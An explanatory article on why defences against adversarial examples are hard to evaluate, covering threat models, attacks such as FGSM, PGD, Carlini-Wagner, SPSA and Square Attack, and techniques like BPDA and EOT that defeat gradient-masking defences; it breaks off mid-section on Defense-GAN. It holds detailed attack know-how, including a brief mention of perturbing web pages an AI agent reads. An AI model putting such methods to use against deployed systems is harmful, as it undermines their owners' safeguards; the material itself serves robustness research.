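# Why defences against adversarial examples are hard to evaluate: many ways to attack, and too many perturbations to check

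## What a robustness evaluation measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, a change too faint for a person to notice makes a neural network label a photograph of something else as an ostrich. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and produced such changes for every image they tried, in every network they studied. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces earlier instances to 1988, and to linear spam filters in 2004.

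A defence is a way of building or training a model so that small changes to its input no longer fool it. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) counted more than 200 papers proposing defences. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) report that other researchers quickly showed most such papers to be wrong, and they attribute much of this to the difficulty of testing. Understanding that difficulty requires knowing exactly what a test of a defence measures.

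### The classifier and the threat model

An image classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a label. A 32×32 colour picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, holds 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The network turns them into one raw score per class, called a logit, and answers with the class that has the largest logit. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that it labels correctly. An attacker adds a perturbation δ, also 3,072 numbers, to a picture x and succeeds if x + δ is still a valid picture and the network labels it wrongly.

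If the size of the perturbation δ is unlimited, the attacker can simply replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted changes. Carlini and colleagues regard this as a condition of doing science, because without a threat model either no experiment could refute the claim or almost any experiment would.

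An attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Sometimes only one kind of mistake matters. People who defend malware detectors worry about malicious programs that pass as harmless, and may not care about harmless programs that are flagged as malicious.

The permitted changes are usually limited by size. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed, measured by an ℓp norm: ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value, ℓ2 is the Euclidean length of δ, ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and ℓ0 is the number of values changed. The most common choice for CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets every value change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that one standard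 network labels 94.78% of clean test pictures correctly and 0% under attack at this budget.

Real attackers have no reason to keep their changes within an ℓp-norm bound. A malware author can rewrite as much of a program as she likes, provided it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues admit that ℓp threat models are highly limited, but argue that they are precise enough to test and that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

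### Two measures of robustness

Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. Behind it stand two standard measures. One fixes the budget and asks how badly the model can do:

worst-case loss = average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here f is the model, y the correct label and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. If L simply counts 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this measure is one minus robust accuracy. The other measure fixes the outcome and asks how little it takes:

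mean smallest perturbation = average over (x, y) of [ min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y ]

An input survives at budget ε exactly when its smallest successful perturbation is larger than ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use this to plot robust accuracy as a curve, which starts at clean accuracy when ε is zero and falls as the budget grows. The mean smallest perturbation doesn't determine the shape of this curve. For example, if three pictures have smallest perturbations of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, one survives at a budget of 0.03. If the values are instead 0.026, 0.027 and 0.027, the mean is the same but none survives.

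Curves for different models can also cross, so "more robust" is meaningful only at a stated budget. When Scionis and colleagues changed the budget ε from its customary value and ranked defences with AutoAttack, the usual suite of four attacks, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking under ℓ2. All ten models for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, moved at least two places under ℓ∞.

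### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Evaluators usually cannot compute the maximum or minimum in these formulas exactly for a network of useful size. Instead, they run an attack, a procedure that searches for a δ within the budget, and record what it finds. A success proves that the model can be fooled on that input, because anyone can feed the altered picture to the model and check its answer. A failure means either that no such δ exists or that the search missed it. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a theoretical paper on text classifiers, concludes that authors should report a failed attack together with its search procedure and should not offer it as evidence of robustness.

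Measured robust accuracy can be higher than the true figure but never lower, because the inputs that survive an attack include all the robust ones plus any others for which the attack failed to find an adversarial example. For the same reason, the highest loss an attack finds is at most the true maximum, and the smallest adversarial perturbation it finds is at least as large as the true minimum.

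*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) contrasts robustness evaluation with ordinary testing. In ordinary testing, the average loss on held-out pictures is an unbiased estimate of the average loss in general, and more pictures make it more precise. The loss under a particular attack underestimates the true adversarial loss, and adding pictures does not reduce that bias. The paper calls the gap between true and measured adversarial loss the model's "obscurity" to that attack, and the gap can be very large. One defence it re-examined, which cleaned up images before classifying them, had kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet under its original kind of evaluation but kept 0% under the paper's stronger attack.

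A made-up example with ten test images and three attacks shows how several attacks combine. The model labels all ten images correctly when they are unaltered, and the attacks all work under the same threat model.

| Attack | Images fooled | Accuracy left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| C | 7 | 90% |
| A, B and C, best result for each image | 1 to 7 | 30% |

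An evaluator who reports only the strongest single attack will claim 60% robust accuracy. But an attacker needs only one success per image and may use a different attack each time, so only images 8, 9 and 10 withstand every attack, and the combined figure is 30%. Attack C seems weak on its own but still lowers the combined figure by ten points. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to take the best attack for each image before averaging. They add that in practice the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined figure, so a gap of 30 points is larger than one should normally expect.

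The combined 30% is also an upper bound. A fourth attack that fools the network on image 8 would lower it to 20%, and no further attack could raise it. The evaluator knows only that three attacks failed on images 8, 9 and 10, and would need a mathematical proof about those images to bound the figure from below. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which studies networks that label every pixel of a picture, also takes the most damaging of three attacks for each image, and still warns that the result may be too optimistic. Scionis and colleagues make the same complaint about AutoAttack, since a high score may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and the score alone doesn't show which.

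### A negative claim, and why sampling cannot settle it

Calling a model robust means claiming that no attack on it works, which is why Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal". One working attack disproves the claim, but no number of failed attacks can prove it, because an attack that nobody has thought of yet might work.

Carlini's earlier web page gives the analogy of a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places, which an attacker breaks by shifting the letters back. If the designer changes the shift to 14, they can correctly claim that the known attack fails, but the new cipher is exactly as weak as the old one. Something similar had already happened with a defence called defensive distillation. It stopped an existing attack for superficial reasons, and small modifications to the attack got past it. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016)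 concludes that stopping one sub-optimal attack does not imply stopping the others.

Random sampling works very well for measuring average accuracy. A thousand test pictures will estimate a clean accuracy near 95% to within a point or two. Trying permitted perturbations at random would also avoid the need to choose an attack, but it fails to measure the worst case, which may be extremely rare. Carlini and colleagues give the arithmetic for a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have a chance of 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, just under 0.1%, of hitting even one failure. Random testing will nearly always miss these failures, but a deliberate search may find one.

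Szegedy and colleagues compared crafted perturbations with random noise on a small network that reads handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Crafted perturbations with an average size of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square) made the network misread every digit. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3, about five times the size of the crafted changes, caused errors on 5% of digits. An evaluator who relied on noise would have reported at least 95% accuracy for this network, even though much smaller crafted changes reduced its accuracy to zero.

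### Why the attacker knows the defence

Threat models also state what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, she knows everything about the model, including its parameters and any defence built into it. In a black-box attack, she sees only the model's outputs, or has no access to the model and must work from another one. NIST places a range of grey-box attacks between these two, such as those in which the attacker knows the network's architecture but not its parameters.

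Evaluators normally assume the white-box attacker. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle (1883) from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a key. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to classifiers, and allow a defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A defence can therefore keep secret the random numbers it draws afresh for each prediction, as long as the attacker knows how it draws them. A single fixed random vector added to the network's outputs doesn't qualify, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the output she expects from the one she sees. The white-box assumption also has a logical advantage, since robustness against an attacker with full knowledge implies robustness against one with less, but not the reverse.

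Few real attackers probably fit the white-box assumptions, which NIST itself calls very strong. NIST cites a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation. A defence that a white-box attack breaks might still be worth having against such attackers, but that is a narrower claim, which needs its own threat model and evaluation. Even if true, it would not show that the model has no adversarial examples within its budget.

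### Ways of searching and kinds of change

A threat model may restrict which changes the attacker makes, but it should not restrict how she searches for them. Carlini and colleagues can think of few reasonable settings in which an attacker could run 100 steps of a search but not 1,000. "Trying many attacks" can mean trying many changes or trying many ways of searching for them, and the two are easy to confuse.

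An attack family is a way of searching for adversarial perturbations. Some attacks follow the model's gradients, which show how to nudge each input value to increase the loss. Others use only the model's answers to queries, or craft the perturbation on a different model, since it may also fool the target. A perturbation type is the set of changes allowed, such as those within an ℓ∞ budget, those within an ℓ2 budget, or rotations up to some angle. Adding an attack family tightens the estimate of robust accuracy for a given perturbation type, whereas changing the type changes the quantity being estimated. If attack C in the ten-image case had rotated image 7 while A and B kept to an ℓ∞ budget, measured robust accuracy would be 40% under ℓ∞ and 30% under a wider threat model that permits both ℓ∞ changes and rotations.

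The same distinction determines what counts as breaking a defence. Suppose its designers claim robustness to ℓ2 perturbations of length up to 1.5. According to Carlini and colleagues, an attacker who produces adversarial examples with an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.1 has learnt something useful about the model but has not refuted the claim. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.1 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 5.5, far above the claimed limit of 1.5.

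### Adversarial training and the two feature spaces

Adversarial training, the defence that comes up most often in this field, repeatedly generates adversarial examples against the current model during training and teaches the model their correct labels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) tested it on handwritten digits with a fast one-step gradient attack, and the error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise within the same perturbation budget left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise, so random sampling was a poor substitute for an attack in training, as it is in testing.

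In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote the method as a single problem of choosing the model's parameters to minimise the worst-case loss defined above. Attacking is the inner maximisation and training is the outer minimisation. The upper-bound problem applies here too, since one can never be certain that an attack has found the worst perturbation, and the model learns to resist whatever the attack did find. The 17.9% figure comes from testing with the attack used in training, which Carlini and colleagues warn is likely to overestimate robustness.

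The evaluator must also choose whether to perturb the input or the values that a hidden layer computes. Both are called "features". Goodfellow and colleagues use the word for values that go into the network, such as pixels, while Szegedy and colleagues mostly use it for hidden-layer values. "Feature space" can therefore mean either space, and a small step in one need not be small in the other. The two groups disagreed about which to perturb in training. Szegedy and colleagues had the impression that examples made for the higher layers helped most. Goodfellow and colleagues usually got better results by perturbing the input, because a network whose hidden values had no upper limit made them so large that a perturbation of fixed size hardly mattered. A budget on hidden values therefore depends on a scale that the network can change in training, whereas a budget of eight brightness steps on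 the input is the same for every model.

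## How adversarial examples are crafted

To craft an adversarial example, an attacker needs a score that rises as the model gets closer to a mistake, and a way to choose which perturbation to try next. The method of choosing depends mostly on whether the attacker has the model's parameters and can therefore compute its gradients.

### One step along the gradient

Most attacks use the cross-entropy loss, L(x, y) = −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class y. The gradient of this loss with respect to the input x, written ∇L, contains the rate at which the loss changes as each input value increases. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 input values, and a single backward pass through the network computes the rates for all of them.

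Goodfellow and colleagues built the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on this gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The attacker moves every value by the whole budget ε, up where its slope is positive and down where it is negative, and clips any value that leaves the valid range. Under an ℓ∞ budget, ignoring the sizes of the slopes doesn't weaken the attack if the loss is a linear function of the input. Each value then adds its slope times its change to the loss, so the total is largest when every value moves to its limit. (A later section explains why these small changes add up to more in larger inputs.) *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) gives the ℓ2 version, which uses the gradient itself, rescaled to length ε.

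For logistic regression, a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst permitted perturbation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. But a deep network's loss is curved, so the slope at x may be a poor predictor of the loss a full ε away.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared FGSM with a version that takes many small steps. Each attack had to produce a particular wrong label, chosen at random, and could use whatever budget it needed. FGSM succeeded on 42% of handwritten digits and 2% of ImageNet photographs, while the many-step version succeeded on 100% and 99%. A larger budget couldn't make up the difference, because it only moves FGSM further along a direction fixed at the start.

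### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard many-step attack. Despite its name, it climbs the loss. Mądry and colleagues start it from a random point x₀ within the budget and repeat

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves a point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the projection just clips each value to within ε of its original value. The attacker recomputes the gradient after every step, so the search can change direction where the loss surface curves.

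A one-dimensional example shows why taking several smaller steps can help. Suppose the input is a single number x that starts at 0, the budget is 1, the loss is sin(πx), and an attack succeeds if it raises the loss above 0.8. The loss slopes upwards at x = 0, so FGSM takes one full step to x = 1, where the loss is back to 0, and fails. An attack that takes steps of 0.25 moves first to x = 0.25, where the loss is 0.71, and then to x = 0.5, where the loss is 1 and the attack succeeds.

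More steps of size 1 would not have helped. At x = 1 the loss rises to the left, so the second step returns to x = 0, and the search alternates between these two points forever. Steps of 0.1 are short enough, but the attacker needs three of them, because the loss is only 0.59 after two steps and reaches 0.81 after three.

Whether the attack succeeds also depends on its starting point. Below x = −0.5 the loss rises to the left, so a search that starts there ends at x = −1, the edge of the budget, where the loss is 0. If the attacker draws her starting point evenly from −1 to 1 and takes steps of 0.25, a quarter of the starts fail this way and the rest succeed. The chance that three independent starts all fail is only 1 in 64, which is why evaluators restart PGD several times and keep the best result for each image.

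According to *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023), an idealised version of this search stops when either the gradient is zero or the point lies on the surface of the permitted region and the gradient points straight out of it. A point with zero gradient may be a maximum, but it may also be a saddle point, from which the loss still rises in some direction that the gradient doesn't indicate.

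Traps like these could have made PGD useless on real networks, whose loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. For both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, the searches ended about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, yet their final losses were all similar. The group conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, which they called a "universal" adversary among such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

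### Looking for the smallest perturbation

PGD looks for a mistake within a given budget. Other attacks look for the smallest perturbation that causes one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write Carlini and Wagner's attack as

maximise over x′: L(x′, y) − λ‖x′ − x‖

The weight λ controls how strongly the search penalises distance from the original picture. If λ is too large, the search stays too close to the original to find a mistake. If it is too small, the search finds a mistake but goes much further than necessary. The attacker therefore repeats the search many times, raising λ after a success and lowering it after a failure, and halves the range of candidate values each time. Carlini and Wagner's formula puts a weight c on the loss instead, so their c corresponds to 1/λ. When they compared versions of the attack, they used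 20 rounds of adjusting c with 10,000 gradient steps in each, or 200,000 steps per picture.

They also replaced cross-entropy. For a target class t, with zᵢ the logit of class i, the attack maximises

L = min( zₜ − max over i ≠ t of zᵢ , κ )

This is the target class's score minus the highest score of any other class, capped at κ. With κ = 0, it stops increasing once the target's score matches the highest other score, while a larger κ favours inputs that the model misclassifies confidently.

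Carlini and Wagner chose this loss after testing seven candidates on the same digit network with the same optimiser. With random target classes, the chosen loss succeeded on 100% of pictures, while two of the others succeeded on only 44%. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time but needed larger perturbations. Its average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original picture and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A weight c large enough to start the search was therefore roughly a million times too large by the end, so the optimiser moved towards misclassification without keeping the perturbation small.

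In the ℓ∞ version of the attack, minimising the norm directly makes the search oscillate without making progress. The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so a gradient step shrinks that change and ignores another that is almost as large. On the next step the two swap roles. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by 10% each time all the changes fell below it.

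DeepFool does without λ and heads straight for the decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes. For a linear model with two classes and score f(x) = w · x + b, the nearest point on the boundary has an exact formula:

x′ = x − f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b, the distance from x to the decision boundary is |f(x)| / ‖w‖. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point, steps to the nearest of the flat boundaries this gives, and repeats until the label changes. This is quick, but the point where it first crosses the real, curved boundary may not be the closest one. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison on CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 perturbation was 0.85 for DeepFool and 0.17 for their own attack. An evaluator using only DeepFool would have overstated the mean smallest perturbation at least fivefold. Carlini and Wagner used their own reimplementation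 of DeepFool, but this hardly affects the conclusion, because any perturbation that changes the label is an upper bound on the smallest one.

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein published in 2020, uses the same linear approximation but biases every step towards the original picture. After crossing the boundary, it moves part of the way back and searches for a closer crossing. Both methods use the network's gradients to estimate where the boundary is, so misleading gradients make the estimate wrong.

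### Attacks that only query the model

An attacker who receives scores but no gradients can estimate the gradient from the scores. Uesato and colleagues used a method called SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which changes all the input values at once. It draws a random vector v whose entries are each +1 or −1, queries the model a short distance h to either side of x, and computes

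estimated gradient = average over many v of [ L(x + hv) − L(x − hv) ] / (2h) · v

If moving along v raises the loss, the estimate points partly along v, and averaging over many vectors cancels most of the noise. The attacker then takes steps and projects as in PGD. SPSA measures how the loss changes over a distance h, while an exact gradient describes only an infinitesimally small neighbourhood, so SPSA can work where exact gradients are useless. Uesato and colleagues also tried two other estimators and thought the choice of estimator didn't matter much.

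SPSA needs many queries. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) ran it on images of digits in batches of 8,192 for 200 steps, which takes more than 1.6 million evaluations per image. SPSA is still a hill climb from one starting point, so like PGD it can stop at a low local maximum.

Square Attack (Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) searches at random instead of estimating gradients, so it does not need the model's scores to change smoothly. Its ℓ∞ version begins by adding vertical stripes of +ε and −ε to the picture. At each step it picks a random square patch, shifts each colour channel inside the patch to +ε or −ε from its original value, and keeps the change only if the model's scores move towards a mistake. The patches shrink as the search continues. The search stalls when no single patch change moves the scores towards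 a mistake, even if changing two patches together would.

An attacker who sees only the model's labels can't tell whether a failed attempt came close. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2018, gets round this by starting from a picture that the model already labels wrongly, such as random noise. It takes a random sideways step at a constant distance from the original picture, then a small step towards the original, and keeps the move only if the label is still wrong. It therefore moves closer to the original along the boundary between right and wrong labels. Each query yields very little information, so the attack needs many queries, and it may settle at a point that is closer to the original than nearby points on the boundary, even if a closer one exists elsewhere.

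Query attacks are also useful to an evaluator who has the whole model. Even with full access to the defence, Tramèr and colleagues sometimes switched to them because the loss was hard to differentiate.

### Borrowing another model, or another picture's features

In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts adversarial examples on a substitute model and then submits them to the target, so she needs no access to the target during the search. The substitute may be a public classifier or a model she has trained to imitate the target's answers. Goodfellow and colleagues crafted FGSM examples on an ordinary digit network, and their adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of them. When they ran FGSM with full access to the adversarially trained network, it misclassified only 17.9%. Full access should make an attack stronger, so this small difference suggests that FGSM was not finding that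 network's worst perturbations.

A transfer attack searches for adversarial examples on a substitute model, so even a perfect search may find nothing that fools the target. Uesato and colleagues describe a model that lost almost no accuracy to a transfer attack, although its true accuracy under attack was 0%. Carlini and Wagner raised κ, which sets how confident the substitute's mistake must be, because confident mistakes transfer better.

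Attacking several substitutes together also helps. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) ran PGD on the average loss of an ensemble of detectors for AI-generated images to find perturbations that exploit weaknesses the detectors share. They treat failure on the perturbed images as strong evidence that a detector isn't robust, but a good score as inconclusive.

Sabour and colleagues (2016) changed the objective instead. The attacker picks a natural picture x* from another class and looks for a perturbation that makes her own picture resemble it inside the network:

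minimise over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x*)‖

Here φ(x) is the output of a hidden layer for x. The budget still limits changes to the input, but the attack measures its progress in the hidden feature space. If the match is close, every later layer, and any detector that reads those layers, computes nearly what it would for x*. Tramèr and colleagues found the method effective against many defences that try to detect adversarial examples. Because it uses gradients, it has the same problems as other gradient-based attacks. It can also halve the distance to x* in feature space without changing the label, and a poor choice of x* or layer can make a close match impossible within the budget.

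### What "we ran PGD" leaves open

Anyone who runs one of these attacks must choose a loss, an optimiser, a step size, a number of steps, the starting points and, for a targeted search, a target class. The name of the attack specifies only some of these choices. For example, the following four tests are all called PGD. Mosbach and colleagues ran two of them on the same digit-classifying networks. *MemLoss* (2025), a paper on adversarial training, ran the third on CIFAR-10. Durgule ran the fourth on small pictures of clothing in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026).

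| Test | Steps | Step size as a share of the budget | Starts per picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosbach and colleagues, default | 40 | 3% | 1 |
| Mosbach and colleagues, strongest | 200 | 65% | 10,000 |
| *MemLoss* | 40 | 32% | 5 |
| Durgule | 20 | 25% | 3 |

The default in the top row can move a pixel by at most 1.3 times the budget over the whole run, so a search that starts in the wrong direction has little room to correct itself. The strongest version computes two million gradients per picture, compared with 40 for the default. Some evaluators avoid relying on one step size. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) runs PGD with steps of ε/4 and of ε/10, restarts both, adds a one-step attack and pools the results.

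The target class can matter as much as the step size. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on images of digits, FGSM made the classifier choose the easiest wrong label for every picture, a random wrong label for 42% and the hardest for none. They consider that an untargeted attack takes less computation but is often less accurate than attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the best result. For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, they tried only 100 targets per picture.

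Standard suites fix many of these choices in advance. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) gives this as one reason AutoAttack is popular. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD with FAB and Square Attack. But people change the suites too. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports AutoAttack results without FAB, with 40 steps instead of the usual 100, on a quarter of the test pictures. Its reasons are sensible, since FAB posed no threat to its models and attacks on vulnerable pictures usually succeed within a few steps, but the test is still weaker than standard AutoAttack.

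### How far the settings move the result

Mosbach and colleagues measured the effect of such choices. They re-examined a family of defences from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018), which reported raising accuracy under PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%. One of these defences, logit squeezing, penalises large logits during training, and another, clean logit pairing, penalises differences between the logits of pairs of unaltered pictures. Nobody had released models trained in these two ways, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own. They then attacked 1,000 digits using PGD with a fixed budget of 76.5 of 255 brightness steps, changing only the attack's settings.

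| Model | 40 small steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Better settings for the same attack, under the same threat model, reduced the logit-squeezing model's accuracy under attack from 70.6% to 5.0%. The adversarially trained model lost only about seven percentage points. A single run of SPSA, which belongs to another attack family, left the logit-squeezing model at 54.1%, so switching families would have revealed much less of the defence's weakness than improving the settings did.

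On CIFAR-10, the attack's settings even changed which of two defences looked better. Under the default PGD, logit squeezing kept 27.0% accuracy and adversarial training kept 16.0%. Under the strongest settings, logit squeezing kept 1.7% and adversarial training kept 6.7%.

These results also limit the conjecture that PGD is universal. For the model with clean logit pairing, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses of 10,000 restarts around individual digits. For some digits, only a few starts reached a loss above −ln 0.1, about 2.3. Above that value, the correct class has a probability below one tenth, so at least one of the other nine classes must be more likely. Mądry and colleagues had found no such outliers in ten times as many restarts, but on networks without these penalties. Whether a handful of restarts is enough therefore depends on the model, and for a new defence nobody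 knows yet.

Software can hide the same differences. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attack implementations on nine networks, allowing each a fixed number of passes through the model. It scored each implementation by how closely it matched the best result from any attack across all perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10, the version of PGD that AutoAttack uses scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps largely to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss, which users may never check.

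For some models, the attack's settings hardly matter. *MemLoss* reports that more steps or restarts lowered the robust accuracy of its adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model only slightly. In *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks, running five transfer attacks for five times as many iterations raised their success rates against a defended model by only two or three percentage points. Durgule's loss curves levelled off before the twentieth step, which suggests that longer runs from the same starting points would have added little.

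Restarts can also raise an attack's success without changing which model looks more robust. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared two kinds of image model that differ in how they weigh the parts of a picture. PGD succeeded more often against both kinds when given three random starts per picture, but the same kind still looked more fragile. Mosbach and colleagues, by contrast, had seen the order flip on CIFAR-10, and nothing in their default run indicated that it would.

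## Defences that hide gradients

Better settings can help an attack only if the gradient it follows is useful. Some defences make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking. Robust accuracy measured with PGD is then high, because PGD can't find adversarial examples that a query attack or a transfer attack may still find.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can hide its gradients. The gradients may be missing or wrong ("shattered"), change at random from one run to the next ("stochastic"), or become extremely small or large in a long computation ("vanishing" or "exploding"). The paper presents a way to recover a usable gradient in each case.

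### Shattered gradients and a stand-in function

Suppose a classifier takes a single number x, rounds it to one decimal place and computes the score 5x − 2.6 from the rounded value. A negative score means "cat" and a positive one "dog". The input x = 0.5 scores −0.1, and the budget is 0.1. Moving x to 0.49 or 0.51 doesn't change the rounded value, so the score stays the same and the gradient is zero. A gradient attack that starts at 0.5 therefore never moves, even though x = 0.6 is within the budget and scores 0.4, which means "dog".

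Athalye and colleagues' remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defence unchanged on the forward pass, but replaces the part that hides the gradient with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. Rounding barely changes its input, so the simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. The estimated gradient of the score is then 5, so the attacker increases x by the full budget, to 0.6.

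The forward pass has to keep the real rounding. An attacker who dropped the rounding from both passes would be attacking 5x − 2.6 itself, which turns positive just above 0.52. She might stop at 0.53, which the real classifier rounds to 0.5 and still calls a cat. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on both passes made the attack many times less effective against one real defence and useless against another.

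A query attack can also succeed here if it compares points that are far enough apart. SPSA with h = 0.06 compares x = 0.44 with x = 0.56, which round to 0.4 and 0.6, and measures a rise in the score from −0.6 to 0.4. With h = 0.01 it measures no change.

Several real defences work much like the rounding. One cleaned up ImageNet photographs before classifying them, by JPEG compression, reducing the number of brightness levels, or replacing small patches with similar ones from clean pictures. Its strongest versions kept over 60% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, with averaging for the randomised versions, and reduced the strongest version's accuracy to 0% at the smallest budget its designers had considered.

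Thermometer encoding needed a different stand-in because its output does not resemble its input. With ten levels, it turns a pixel value of 0.66 into the string 1111110000, where each digit is 1 if the value exceeds that digit's threshold and 0 otherwise. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp that is zero below the threshold and rises steadily above it. The designers had reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the encoding alone, but the new attack reduced it to 0%.

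When the designers combined the encoding with adversarial training, they reported 80% accuracy under attack, but the new attack reduced it to 30%. An adversarially trained model without the encoding kept about 50% accuracy at the same perturbation budget, so the encoding made the model less robust. According to Athalye and colleagues, the designers had trained the model against their own, fairly weak attack, and it had learnt to resist only that attack.

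BPDA is still effective against simple clean-up steps. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested it on pictures of online shop pages that an AI agent reads. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. The second attacker used BPDA and also took the worst of several perturbations for each page, so BPDA may not account for the whole drop. The test used only 60 pages, so both figures are uncertain by several points, but their 95% intervals don't overlap.

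### Stochastic gradients and averaging

Some defences draw random numbers for every prediction. The gradient then depends on the draw, and a perturbation that works for one draw may fail on the next.

Suppose raising a pixel value adds 3 to the loss under half the draws and subtracts 1 under the other half. Raising it adds 1 on average, so the attacker should raise it. But PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. If it uses one draw per step, it moves the pixel up and down equally often and makes no net progress.

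Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws t before each step:

∇ E[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] = E[ ∇ L(f(t(x)), y) ] ≈ average of the gradient over k draws

With k = 10, the average in the example has the right sign about 95% of the time. Athalye and colleagues also used ten draws against a defence called stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off some of a network's hidden values. Its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step. Averaging and a fix for divisions by numbers close to zero reduced the defended network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

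Another defence resizes each picture at random to between 299 and 330 pixels across, then places it at random on a blank background 331 pixels across. This gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. Its designers attacked a small fixed set of them, measured 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack on many more as computationally impossible. But EOT can estimate the average over all the combinations by drawing a fresh sample at each step. It reduced accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten random draws.

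### Vanishing gradients and a change of variable

Other defences run a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of all these steps, so the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or explode. If each of 100 steps halves it, for example, about one part in 10³⁰ is left.

Defense-GAN, one defence that hides gradients, uses a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture. To classify a picture x, it searches by gradient descent for the z whose picture G(z) is closest to x, and then classifies G(z) instead of x. An attacker who differentiates through the whole search gets a poor gradient.

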